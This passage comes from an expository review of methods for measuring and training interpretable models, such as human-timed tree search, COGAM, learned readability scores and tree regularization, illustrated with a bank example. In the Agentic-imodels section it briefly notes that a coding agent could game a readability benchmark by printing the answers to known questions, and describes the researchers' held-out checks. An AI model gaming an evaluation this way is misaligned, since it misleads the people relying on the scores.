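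Random settings can miss good trees. Since 2018, other researchers have developed ways to list the accurate trees systematically. They use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that finds every sparse tree in this set, meaning every tree with few leaves. A user can then easily ask for, say, the ten best trees. For one dataset, on congressional votes, the list contained only one tree, so timing people would have been pointless.

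These lists take a lot of memory and computing time. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, a program that approximates them with orders of magnitude less of both, and reports that it regularly recovers almost all of the trees. Either TreeFARMS or PRAXIS could do the second step of the 2018 procedure, but only TreeFARMS guarantees the complete list. A bank that used PRAXIS or 500 random attempts could still overlook an accurate small tree.

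### Predicting the times of untested trees

After each round of timing, Lage and colleagues use a Gaussian process to estimate the response times of all untested models. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a Gaussian process as a probability distribution over functions in which any finite set of values follows a joint normal distribution. Here, the function takes a tree and returns its response time. The process assumes that similar trees take similar times, and gives each untested tree a predicted time and an uncertainty.

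The researchers therefore need a measure of how similar two decision trees are, which they call a kernel, and they base it on feature importances. A feature's importance is its share of the tree's success in separating the categories, so the importances in one tree add up to 1. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to the same extent.

Suppose the bank has timed one tree, and its officers took 14 seconds on average. The bank expects trees in general to take 19 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds from tree to tree. With one timed tree, and with the scale of the kernel set to 1, the formulas are:

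```
similarity     = exp(−squared distance between importances / 2)
predicted time = 19 + similarity × (14 − 19)
uncertainty    = 5 × √(1 − similarity²)
```

The table applies them to two untested trees, with times rounded to the nearest second.

| | Balance | Missed payment | Income | Similarity | Predicted time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed tree | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | | | |
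| Tree A | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.98 | 14 s | 1 s |
| Tree B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 16 s | 4 s |

Tree A uses the same two features as the timed tree in nearly the same proportions, so the process predicts nearly the same time, with little uncertainty. Tree B relies mostly on income, so the timed tree provides little information about it. Its predicted time is therefore closer to the general average of 19 seconds and more uncertain. When the bank has timed several trees, the process combines their times, generally giving the most weight to trees similar to the one whose time it is predicting.

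Lage and colleagues' settings treat the measured times as nearly exact. A Gaussian process can allow for measurement error if the researcher adds the squared standard error of each mean to the calculation. They added only 0.0000001, to prevent numerical problems, although an average over seven or nine people has a much larger error. If the timed tree's mean had a standard error of 2 seconds, allowing for it would raise Tree A's uncertainty from 1 second to about 2. Without this allowance, one unusually slow session can make the search avoid a whole group of similar trees.

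### Choosing which tree to time next

The rule for picking the next tree is called an acquisition function. Lage and colleagues took theirs from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). It subtracts some of the uncertainty from the predicted time and picks the tree with the lowest result:

```
acquisition score = predicted time − κ × uncertainty

Tree A: 14 − 1 × 1 = 13
Tree B: 16 − 1 × 4 = 12
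```

With κ set to 1, the value Lage and colleagues found to work well, the bank would time Tree B next, even though Tree A has the faster predicted time. The score is an optimistic guess at how fast a tree might be. Officers will probably take 13 to 15 seconds on Tree A, so testing it can't improve much on the 14 seconds the bank already has. Tree B could plausibly take 12 seconds or less. If it takes 20, the bank will still have learned that trees based on income are probably slow.

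A higher κ makes the search try unfamiliar trees more often, while a lower one keeps it close to the fastest trees found so far. In this example, the rule picks Tree A when κ is 0 and Tree B when κ is above two-thirds.

The researchers stopped after ten trees and had no rule for judging whether an eleventh would have been worthwhile. The bank could use the acquisition scores to decide, stopping when no untested tree has a score below the fastest time it has measured. In the example, Tree B's score of 12 is below the measured 14 seconds, so the search should continue.

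The measured time of the fastest of ten trees also tends to be too low, because chance partly determines which tree comes first. Suppose all ten trees have a true average of 15 seconds, and each measured average has a standard error of 2 seconds. The lowest measured average would typically be about 12 seconds. The bank could correct for this by timing its officers again on the two fastest trees, with new applicants, and using only the second set of times to plan staff hours.

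Each participant needs less than three minutes per tree to answer eight questions at 20 seconds each. But the program can't choose the next tree until everyone has finished the current one, so ten rounds could take days if the officers answer between other tasks.

### Simulated searches against random choice

Before timing people, Lage and colleagues tested the search on proxies. They treated one proxy, such as mean path length, as the human response time and let the search look up its value for one model at a time. They ran the search 100 times for each proxy, with ten models per run and a different starting point each time, and compared the results with 1,000 random draws of ten models. The search found better models than random choice did for all four proxies, with both the trees and a set of neural networks.

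Choosing trees at random works better than one might expect. If 500 trees all have different scores, the best of ten random ones will rank about 45th on average and has a 65% chance of being in the top tenth. The bank would also know all ten trees in advance, so it could show them to each officer in a different order and finish in one sitting. The search lacks this practical advantage, so it has to find good enough trees to compensate.

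These simulations gave the search the exact value of the proxy each time, so they show that the kernel and the acquisition rule work when measurements are precise. With people, misleading response times can lead the search to spend several of its ten rounds on the wrong kind of tree, but they wouldn't affect a random sample. Lage and colleagues didn't compare the search with random choice using people, so they don't show how much of its advantage remains when measurements are noisy.

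### The runs with people

The researchers then ran the search once on each dataset, using real response times from the machine learning researchers described earlier. After the ten rounds, the participants took two more quizzes as baselines for comparison, one on the tree with the shortest mean path and one on the tree with the fewest features.

The trees weren't large. Judging by the scales on Lage and colleagues' charts, the mean path length was roughly two to four questions, and most trees had about 10 to 30 nodes and two to six features. On both datasets, mean response times fell over the ten rounds and ended close to the times for the two comparison trees.

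The search had no access to the four proxies, but the researchers computed them for each tree it selected. The trees' scores on all four proxies fell as the response times fell. The mushroom search settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and the census search on trees with the fewest features.

None of the differences in response time were statistically significant, but the fall in the proxies supports the claim that the search made real progress. If the times had been pure noise, they would not have tended to push the search towards smaller trees, and practice can't explain why the trees got smaller. This support is limited because there was only one run per dataset. The proxies are also related, so a search that found a group of small trees by chance would improve on all four at once.

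Lage and colleagues' search seems to have found trees that people could simulate about as fast as the trees that scored best on two common proxies. They conclude that the procedure efficiently identified the model people could simulate fastest, which goes further than their data. People worked with at most 12 of the 500 trees for each dataset, and nobody knows how long they would have taken on the rest.

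### Whether timing found anything the proxies had missed

One reviewer's main criticism was that no tree chosen with human response times seemed to beat the trees chosen by an easily computed proxy. If a computer can find a tree that people simulate just as quickly by minimizing path length, the bank doesn't need ten rounds of quizzes.

Lage and colleagues argue that nobody knows the right proxy in advance. In their simulations, different proxies ranked models differently, and the two searches with people ended at trees that did well on different proxies. In the slides for their conference talk, they contrast their approach with the usual one, in which researchers choose a proxy, optimize it, and then run a user study. If that study goes badly, the researchers must then work out which proxy would have been better. The human-in-the-loop procedure uses the results of each study directly to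 choose the next model.

This is a good argument against relying on one proxy, but a weaker one against trying several. The participants were as fast with the path-length tree and the few-features tree as with the trees from the search. The bank could find the best tree by each of the four proxies and time its officers on those. That would take at most 32 questions per person, compared with 80 for the search, and the bank could randomize the order. The reviewer suggested a similar test, in which people would simulate models that vary along each proxy.

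According to the same reviewer, the authors replied that their work could count as evidence for using these proxies in future. The reviewer agreed, but had hoped that involving people would produce a model, or a principle of interpretability, that would be harder to get from the proxies, which didn't happen on these two datasets. With so few participants, people would have had to be about ten seconds faster on a tree from the search for it to stand out clearly, and they probably can't speed up that much on a tree with two or three questions per path. Larger models would leave more room for improvement.

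The case for the procedure is stronger where no proxy exists. Lage and colleagues point out that other tasks can replace simulation, such as finding a model's errors or making a decision with its help. Researchers have some idea which trees people will follow quickly but much less idea which trees will help a loan officer notice a mistake, and a search guided by people's results doesn't require that knowledge in advance.

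The bank can also combine the two approaches. The procedure doesn't require a random starting point, so the bank could use the first four rounds to time the best tree by each proxy and the remaining rounds to search for a faster tree.

### A similarity measure that can overlook length

Another reviewer of Lage and colleagues questioned the kernel. Its predictions are only useful if trees that it treats as similar take people a similar time, and the reviewer thought that models could look alike to the kernel and still differ greatly in how readable they are. The reviewer's example was a set of linear models compared by their weights. With invented numbers and the formula above, it looks like this:

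| | Weights | Multiplications | Similarity to Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | |
| Model 2 | 3, 2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Model 3 | 3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

Models 1 and 3 take the same amount of work, but the kernel gives them almost no similarity. Model 2 takes three times as many multiplications as Model 1, but the kernel implies that the two take nearly the same time.

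Decision trees can have the same problem. Questions near the bottom of a tree usually add little to a feature's importance, because few cases reach them. The bank might have one tree with five nodes and another with 25, both with an importance of about 0.7 for the balance and 0.3 for missed payments. If officers took 30 seconds on the large tree, the process would predict, with little uncertainty, about 30 seconds for the small one too. Uncertainty would then add little to the small tree's acquisition score, so the search would probably never test it.

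In the simulations, though, the search beat random choice even when the goal was to find the tree with the fewest nodes. Feature importances must therefore be somewhat related to tree size, perhaps because trees that use few features also tend to be small. The trimming step probably helped too, since it removed many bottom questions that made no difference to accuracy.

Lage and colleagues list better kernels as future work. One obvious change is to describe each tree by its path length and number of nodes as well as its feature importances. This would bring the proxies back into the procedure, but only to help predict which trees take similar times. If the quizzes showed that officers were slower on trees with fewer nodes, the search would favor trees with more nodes.

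### Later studies that ask for opinions instead of times

Later researchers took up the idea of involving people in the search, but the closest studies asked quicker questions instead of measuring response times. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), participants saw two formulas at a time and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. Meanwhile, a genetic programming system, which breeds new formulas from the most successful earlier ones, searched for formulas to predict house prices or classify credit applicants.

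A small neural network learned from the clicks to predict which formulas each person would prefer. Its inputs were six simple quantities, including the formula's size, its number of operations and the number of variables it used. The system repeatedly showed people the formulas for which the network's predictions were least certain. A run took about ten minutes and produced a trade-off front rather than a single winner above an accuracy threshold. A trade-off front is a set of formulas in which none is better than another on both accuracy and estimated interpretability.

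At the end, the 61 participants, all engineering students, compared formulas from their own run with others of similar accuracy, without knowing which were which. The system had found the others by minimizing size or by using a fixed interpretability formula that earlier researchers had fitted to survey answers from 334 people.

- When the formulas were simple, it largely didn't matter how the system had found them.
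- When they were more complex, students preferred their own run's formulas to those from the fixed formula, by almost 15% for houses and 10% for credit.
- Against size, they preferred their own run's formulas by 20% for houses, but for credit they preferred the ones that minimized size, by about 7%.

Virgolin and colleagues describe the overall preference as only marginal. They suggest that size was enough for the credit data because short linear formulas already predicted it fairly well. This fits the 2018 result, where small trees chosen by proxies were as fast as any that people had helped to find. Human feedback may be more useful when the models are complex enough to be hard to read in several different ways. (The screen displayed each formula's size during the run, which may have encouraged students to judge by it.)

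The researchers also measured how much students differ by ranking about 9,000 formulas by each student's estimated preferences and comparing the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is what random order would give. Two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, though some pairs differed much more. A student's ranking differed from the ranking by size by 0.25 on average. If officers' response times behave similarly, which nobody has shown, the bank could usually choose one tree for everyone, though it might suit a few officers badly.

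In *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta (2023) also kept accuracy as a goal throughout the search instead of treating it as a minimum requirement. Participants rated pictures highlighting the parts of an image that had most influenced a classifier. After each round, the program chose new training settings, retrained the classifier, and showed new pictures.

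They found a trade-off front for every participant, and report that the best settings improved the ratings significantly with little loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over to images the participants hadn't rated during the search, especially those similar to the ones they had. But the study took each participant more than seven hours. Lage and colleagues trained all their trees beforehand, so their participants only had to answer questions.

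Other researchers ask people about parts of a model. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020), a program groups features into concepts and asks the user whether a feature belongs to a concept. A loan officer, for example, might say whether a missed payment belongs under "financial stress". The program uses the suggestions the user has accepted to make better ones. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) describes a program that learns to predict people's feedback on an image classifier's explanations, then uses those predictions as the measure of interpretability.

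None of these studies repeated the timing experiment, so the evidence for choosing models by measured response time still comes from two runs with data from 16 participants. Opinions are quicker to collect, and clicking to choose between two formulas takes far less effort than answering eight simulation questions. But the bank can't learn from opinions how many seconds an officer would save, and people sometimes prefer a form they use less well, as the participants who favoured text over trees did.

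Users can also make the whole choice themselves. *TimberTrek* (2022) presents a program that displays the Rashomon set of trees and lets people filter it by accuracy, height, the number of cases at each leaf, and the features used. They can bookmark the trees they like and note why. A lending manager could use it to remove every tree that relies on a feature the bank isn't allowed to consider. Proxies and response times wouldn't identify those trees. The bank could then time its officers on the few remaining trees.

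## Training for accuracy and ease of reading together

The searches in the previous section chose among already trained models. A developer can also build an estimate of human effort into the training, to search for models that are both accurate and easy to read. The estimate has to come from a formula or a small network, because training can involve thousands of candidate models.

These methods usually produce several models along a trade-off front. Suppose the bank's program builds four trees and estimates how long officers will take on each:

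| | Accuracy | Estimated time per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 78% | 10 s |
| Tree B | 81% | 16 s |
| Tree C | 80% | 20 s |
| Tree D | 83% | 35 s |

Tree B rules out Tree C because it is both more accurate and faster. The other three trees form the front. Over 10,000 applications, moving from B to D would give the bank 200 more correct decisions but take about 53 more hours. *rEGGression* (2025) says that showing the whole front lets the user decide on the best trade-off. Before setting a minimum accuracy, the bank can see how much more time each extra point would take.

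There are two common ways to find a front. One is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

```
training loss = prediction error + λ × estimated effort
```

A small λ gives an accurate but complicated model, and a large λ gives a simple one. The developer trains one model for each value of λ and keeps the best ones. Alternatively, the developer can improve a population of models together, favouring those that no other model beats on both accuracy and ease of reading. This produces a Pareto front in a single run.

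Either way, the result depends on the estimate of effort. If the estimate leaves out something that slows people down, training does not penalize it.

### COGAM and the parts of a chart

A generalized additive model has one curve per feature. Curves with many bends can fit the data closely, but they give the reader more to take in. A sparse linear model is simpler, with a single weight for each of a few features, and it fits on one bar chart. *COGAM*, or Cognitive-GAM (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020), combines the two by drawing curves for some features and bars for others, and leaving the rest out.

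To estimate the effort of reading such a display, the researchers count visual chunks, which are the stretches of a curve between turning points. A curve with three turning points has four chunks. Earlier experiments on graph reading had found that people take longer over a line that changes direction more often. Straight lines and bars get weights of their own:

```
load = chunks in curves + 1.83 × straight-line charts + 0.686 × bars
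```

A display with one four-chunk curve, two straight-line charts and five bars has a load of 4 + 3.66 + 3.43, or about 11.1.

The weights come from a study on Mechanical Turk. Of the 1,318 people who tried to take part, 305 passed the screening, which included a chart-reading test. Each participant saw one of 27 displays predicting house prices, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different shares of curves and straight lines. They had to study the display well enough to answer questions from memory, and the researchers recorded how long they studied it. Study time differs from response time in a simulation task, where people can look at the model while they work out an answer.

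Abdul and colleagues fitted the logarithm of reading time to the contents of the display:

```
log(reading time) = 0.039 × chunks in curves
                  + 0.071 × straight-line charts
                  + 0.048 × bars
                  + other terms
```

If the logarithm of reading time is a natural logarithm, each bar adds about 5% to the reading time, each straight-line chart about 7%, and a typical curve, which had 3.4 chunks, about 14%. The full regression, which also included people's age and how well they remembered the display, explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

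The published weight for bars, 0.686, seems to be wrong. Dividing 0.071 by 0.039 gives the published weight for straight lines, apart from rounding, but the same division for bars gives 0.048 / 0.039, or 1.23. The published figure is close to 0.048 / 0.071, which compares a bar with a straight-line chart instead of with a chunk of curve. The difference can reverse a ranking, since four bars have a load of 2.7 with the published weight, which makes them easier to read than one four-chunk curve, and 4.9 with a weight of 1.23, which makes them harder. Bars are quicker to read than straight-line charts with either weight, which is why the researchers used them.

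The evidence for counting turning points is also weak. In the original regression, each additional curve increased reading time, but among displays with the same number of curves, those with more chunks took less time to read. The researchers then combined the two effects because most displays had about the same number of chunks per curve, which also makes the separate effects hard to estimate. The study suggests that more curves take longer to read, but it can't show that bends in a curve slow people down.

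COGAM can represent each of 12 features as a curve or a straight line, or leave it out, which gives 531,441 combinations. To avoid trying them all, it removes features in a fixed order, starting with the least informative about the outcome, and straightens them in another fixed order, starting with those whose relationship to the outcome is closest to a straight line. This leaves only 90 combinations with at least one feature. COGAM fits a model for each, penalizing bends in the remaining curves. It raises the minimum penalty as it removes or straightens features, because the remaining curves would otherwise bend more to make up for the lost accuracy.

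The search takes a shortcut by using a fixed ranking of features, so it can't detect when a feature that looks useless alone is useful alongside others.

The researchers plotted load against accuracy on four public datasets, with accuracy measured on cases they had held back from training.

- For house prices in Boston, some COGAM models were about as accurate as the full set of curves and about as easy to read as the linear model. The chart for wine quality, going by the order in which they list the datasets, had the same shape.
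- For the strength of concrete, going by the same order, accuracy rose gradually with load, so a simpler display meant a less accurate model.
- For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the full set of curves. Some COGAM models had a lower load than the linear model at similar accuracy, because a single curve replaced several bars.

Whether the bank could simplify a model without losing accuracy would therefore depend on its data. It would have to plot the curve for its own loans to find out. The loads in these plots depend on the fitted weights, including the doubtful weight for bars.

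Abdul and colleagues then ran a user study comparing three displays for the Boston data: the linear model, the full set of curves, and one COGAM model. To test the method under the best circumstances, they chose a COGAM model that was about as accurate as the curves and about as easy to read as the linear model. Each participant saw one display. Of 1,858 people who attempted the study, 398 passed the screening, though the three groups they report add up to 381.

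| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to read and memorize the display | Linear and COGAM about equal, both faster than curves |
| Drawing the relationships from memory | Linear and COGAM about equal, both better than curves |
| Matching a chart to its feature | No significant difference |
| Self-reported mental effort | No significant difference |
| Error on counterfactual questions | Smallest with curves, larger with COGAM, largest with linear |

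The last row, which covers the counterfactual questions, conflicts with the others. These questions asked how much the predicted price would change if one feature changed from one value to another, and participants could see the display again while they answered. They made the largest errors with the linear model, although its display was one of the two they read fastest.

Arithmetic probably explains much of this. To use a curve, a person subtracts one height from another, whereas using a bar requires multiplying a weight by the change in the feature. One participant complained that the multipliers left much of the maths to the reader, and another found the negative weights confusing. The load formula includes only what is on the page, not the calculations the reader must then do. If the bank's officers mostly answer questions such as "what if I paid off half my balance?", training for a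 low COGAM load could give them a model that makes their answers less accurate.

The researchers also asked how easy the displays were to understand, but they report the result inconsistently. In their statistical test, the linear model and COGAM were rated easier than the curves, but in their summary they call the linear model the hardest.

### A readability formula learned from a survey

COGAM's researchers decided in advance what to count and used data from people only to set the weights. Such data played a slightly larger role in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), where Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues measured several properties of mathematical formulas and fitted a score to people's answers about the formulas.

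The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas and put questions about them in an online survey, which they shared with university departments and on Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions, each with four options. In 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers.

Half of the questions were about simulation. For example, one gave the formula

```
(5 × x1 + 1) / cos(x2 − 3.14)     with x1 = 8 and x2 = 6.28
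```

and asked which of −410, −41, 410 and −20.5 was closest to the output. The top is 41 and the bottom is about −1, so the answer is −41. Other simulation questions asked people to pick the right graph. The remaining half were about the formula's behaviour when one variable changes, such as whether its value stays within limits. After each answer, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

The score multiplies correctness by confidence. If 80% of answers about a type of formula are right and the average confidence is 3, which becomes two-thirds on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 53%. The researchers grouped formulas that were alike on four properties and left out groups with fewer than ten answers. That reduced the 2,672 answers to 73 data points, to which they fitted this equation:

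```
score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size
             − 0.5 × operations
             − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations
             − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations
```

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and they are nested when one is directly inside another.

The formula x1 × x2 + 3 has five components, two of which are arithmetic operations. Its score is 79.1 − 1.0 − 1.0, or 77.1. The formula sin(sin(x)) has only three components, but two are non-arithmetic operations, one inside the other. Before the nesting penalty, its score is 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8, or 70.7. The penalty lowers it to 66.2 if this counts as one nesting and to 61.7 if it counts as two. Virgolin and colleagues don't say which they mean.

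The researchers tested the equation by leaving out each data point in turn and predicting it from the rest. The equation explained about 55% of the variation in the score (a test R-squared of 0.545). That is a reasonable fit for four simple properties, but the typical error is still 26%. The researchers call the small number of respondents a clear limitation. They also treat the two kinds of question as equally good measures, so the score only partly measures simulation.

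The survey score doesn't include response times, so two formulas get the same score if people are equally correct and confident about them, even if one takes people ten seconds and the other takes two minutes.

With the fitted weights, adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by only 0.9 points, because it adds two components and one operation. A sum of 15 variables therefore scores 66.3, almost the same as one sine nested inside another. With a calculator, the two sines take a few seconds, while the sum takes 14 additions. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people took longer as the number of operations rose, so the sum would probably be much slower to simulate. The bank couldn't use this score to predict staff hours, and training with it could favour long formulas that are easy to understand but slow to work through.

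The researchers then used the equation in genetic programming and compared two versions of the search. One minimized prediction error and maximized the fitted score, while the other followed the usual practice of minimizing error and size. They ran each version 50 times on each dataset, with 1,000 formulas evolving over 100 generations.

The search with the fitted score had significantly lower error on new data than the other search for nine datasets near the accurate end of the front, and for seven further along it. (Virgolin and colleagues count 12 datasets in total but list 13.) The two searches also returned formulas that differed in simplicity. The table gives median results near the accurate end for two of the real-world datasets, with errors on the training data scaled so that always predicting the average would give 1.

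| Dataset | What the search used | Error | Size | Points lost on the fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | Fitted score | 0.501 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Airfoil | Size | 0.566 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Tower | Fitted score | 0.290 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Tower | Size | 0.373 | 6 | 8.4 |

On the Tower data, the fitted score led to longer formulas that were more accurate and, by that score, easier to interpret, as the researchers had hoped. On the airfoil data, it led to formulas that were more accurate but more complicated by both measures. Halfway along its front, the search using the fitted score had five-component formulas with an error of 0.586 on new data, the same error as the five-component formulas from the search that minimized size. In that case, the fitted score added longer formulas but didn't find a better one of the same length.

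The researchers suggest that errors were also lower because a score with four ingredients separates formulas more finely than size does. More formulas can then stay in the population without another beating them on both goals, and the search is less likely to settle too early on one type. This would help accuracy even if the score had little to do with readability. Only the researchers judged the final formulas, which they describe as "arguably more interpretable".

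### Learning one user's preferences during the search

The survey's random formulas may also have been unrepresentative of the formulas that a search produces. Virgolin and colleagues designed ML-PIE partly to address this problem. People using ML-PIE click on the more readable of two formulas while the search is running, so they spend their effort on formulas the search has found.

The network that learns from the clicks gives every formula a readability score, and its training rule uses only the order of the two scores:

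```
loss = score of the rejected formula − score of the preferred formula
```

If the network gives 0.3 to the formula the user prefers and 0.5 to the other, the loss is 0.2. Training then raises the first score and lowers the second. The scores have no fixed meaning, but the search only needs them to rank the formulas.

To decide which pairs to show, the system scores each formula ten times with random parts of the network switched off. If the ten scores differ widely, the network's estimate for that formula is uncertain, and the user's opinion is more informative. Before the first click, the system trains the network on scores from the 2020 equation for 100 random formulas. This gives the search a sensible starting point and lets it proceed if the user is slow to respond.

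The network learned quickly. Its predictions rarely differed from the user's next click, and its uncertainty fell early in the run. But the changing scores seem to have made the search less efficient. The table shows the average squared error on new data for the Boston house prices.

| What the search used | Most accurate formulas | Middle of the front |
|---|---|---|
| The user's clicks | 22.4 | 28.9 |
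| The 2020 equation | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| Size | 22.4 | 24.2 |

The most accurate formulas barely differed. In the middle of the front, errors were significantly higher, by 16% and 19%, when the search used the user's clicks. On the credit data, the three searches had nearly equal errors. Virgolin and colleagues think the noisy network is the likely cause of the higher errors and suggest giving the search more computing time.

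The students' final preferences, described in the previous section, were opinions, just like their clicks. The students never had to work out a formula's output. They also didn't know what the variables stood for, so they could judge only how a formula looked.

Some of the formulas also looked more complicated than they were. One from the middle of a front was

```
(x12 / x12) × (x12 + x12 − x5)
```

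which is the same as 2 × x12 − x5 whenever x12 isn't zero. The system doesn't simplify formulas, partly because this would take too long and partly because the student would then be judging a different formula from the one the network scored. A bank would want to simplify the final formulas before showing them to anyone, and then check whether its officers still preferred the same ones.

In 2024, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues returned to this human-in-the-loop approach in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*. They start from the same premise, that a model's interpretability depends on the observer.

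### Tree regularization of neural networks

Charts and short formulas are readable to begin with, but the same idea can apply to a neural network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained networks whose decisions a small decision tree could imitate. Their penalty, tree regularization, works as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of training cases and record its yes/no decisions.
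2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those decisions, and prune it.
3. Find the tree's mean path length on the same cases.
4. Add λ times that length to the network's training loss.

They chose path length over the number of nodes because a tree, like the chain-shaped loan tree, can be quick to follow for most cases and complicated for a few. A penalty on the number of nodes would count a question that few cases reach as much as one that every case reaches.

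The third step causes a technical problem. Networks learn through small changes to their weights, and the training program has to calculate how each change would affect the loss. It can't do this with path length, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged and occasionally produces a different one. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to predict the path length from the main network's weights. These predictions change smoothly as the weights change, so the program can use them in place of the real path length. The smaller network's training examples come from recent stages of the main network's training, random weights, and restarts of the main network's training.

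This makes training slightly slower. On speech data, one pass with the tree penalty took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 for an ordinary penalty. The second network needs updating only once every 25 passes, which lowers the average to 2,191 seconds per pass.

The researchers compared their penalty with L1 and L2, two common penalties that push a network's weights towards zero. They also trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data. They measured prediction quality by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

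The data covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 53,236 patients with HIV, and recordings of 630 speakers. At short path lengths, the tree penalty generally gave the best predictions:

| Task | Mean path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low count of CD4 blood cells | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, trouble keeping to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
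| Recognizing a type of speech sound | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

This comparison combines the network's AUC with the path length of the tree that imitates it. The two models gave the same prediction for 81% to 93% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital, where a doctor who followed the tree correctly would get a different answer from the network's for about one patient in five.

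This would be a serious problem for a defence attorney or loan officer who wanted to check a particular decision, since a mismatch could mean that either she or the tree had made a mistake. The bank could avoid the problem by using the tree to make the decisions, but it would then have to measure the tree's accuracy on new cases, because the network's AUC would no longer apply.

The trees can still help people judge what a network has learned. Wu and colleagues showed two of them to a sepsis specialist, who found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its questions were about breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave high risks to some young patients with no organ failure and low risks to others who had it. This led to ideas about what the data might be missing.

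The trees were also fairly stable, which matters because an explanation that changed completely each time the bank retrained its network would be hard to trust. On an artificial dataset, 7 of 10 training runs produced exactly the same tree, and the other three produced similar ones.

Wu and colleagues say their networks are easier for people to simulate, but they base this on path length rather than a timed study. They consider trees with a mean path length of up to 25 small enough to simulate by hand. At 4 seconds per question plus 8 seconds for everything else, as in the earlier calibration example, a tree at that limit would take an average of nearly two minutes per case. The trees that Lage and colleagues tested had about two to four questions per path, so their response times provide little evidence about paths this long.

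Sometimes no small tree can imitate an accurate network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore allows a separate tree for each region of the data, and an expert can define the regions in advance. For example, doctors already use different rules for surgical patients and others. At each point in training, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) penalizes only the region whose tree has the longest average decision path. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by oversimplifying the easy regions while the hard ones stayed complicated.

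*Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) applies a related penalty to trees that spread each prediction over many leaves. The penalty concentrates each prediction on a few leaves, so a person has fewer paths to inspect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one measure of this concentration rose from 0.10 to 0.85 for one tree and from 0.44 to 0.83 for another. With the penalty, the trees classified about 61% to 66% of the photographs correctly. They were still hard for a person to simulate because each question in the tree combines many inputs.

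### Coding agents that design readable models

Research on readable formulas still relies heavily on size as a measure of readability. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) names bloat, where a formula grows without performing better, as one of the main obstacles to interpretability. Evaluation has changed somewhat. *SRBench++* (2025), which compares 12 programs that search for formulas, includes interpretation by subject experts.

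A larger change is to let an AI system invent new kinds of model and have a language model test how readable they are. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to invent the models. Over many rounds, an agent writes the code for a new kind of model, receives scores for prediction and readability, and tries to improve both. Nine runs produced 467 working models.

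To score readability, they fit each model to invented data and give GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, nothing but a printed description of the result. For a linear model, the description might be

```
y = 2.98 × x0 + 1.97 × x1 + 0.03 × x2 + 0.01
```

GPT-4o then answers questions such as what the model predicts when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the correct answer is 5.97), which input matters most, or which value would produce a given output. The readability score is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly.

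Because the formulas are invented and their inputs are unnamed, language models can't predict the outputs from general knowledge, as they often could with the classifiers in the ConSim tests. A coding agent could still cheat by printing the answers to known questions in the description. The researchers told the agents not to do this, and kept 157 of their 200 questions out of the search to check the results.

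To compare predictive performance, they ranked all the new models and 16 existing ones on 65 datasets, then rescaled the average ranks so that lower values are better.

| Model | Prediction rank | Held-out questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, the best existing predictor | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, designed by Claude Code | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, designed by Codex | 0.36 | 80% |

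The most readable existing models were ordinary linear regression, at 69%, and a small tree, at 66%. Both predicted much worse, with ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. By these measures, the agents found models that were nearly as accurate as the best predictor and slightly more readable than linear regression. Singh and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to datasets the agents hadn't used.

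But the researchers designed these models for AI agents to read, and no people took the tests. A language model can get through a long printed formula that a loan officer would give up on, and the tests, like ConSim, count only correct answers. They say the same loop could optimize other tools. A bank could replace the language model's score with an equation fitted to its own officers' response times, then time the officers again on the models along the resulting front.

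## How much accuracy easy simulation costs

A trade-off front shows the bank how much officers' time each extra point of accuracy would take on its own loans. On some datasets, the most accurate model is barely better than one people can follow in seconds, while on others every simplification makes the predictions worse. Researchers disagree about which is more common, partly because they disagree about what counts as a simple model.

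### Two positions on the trade-off

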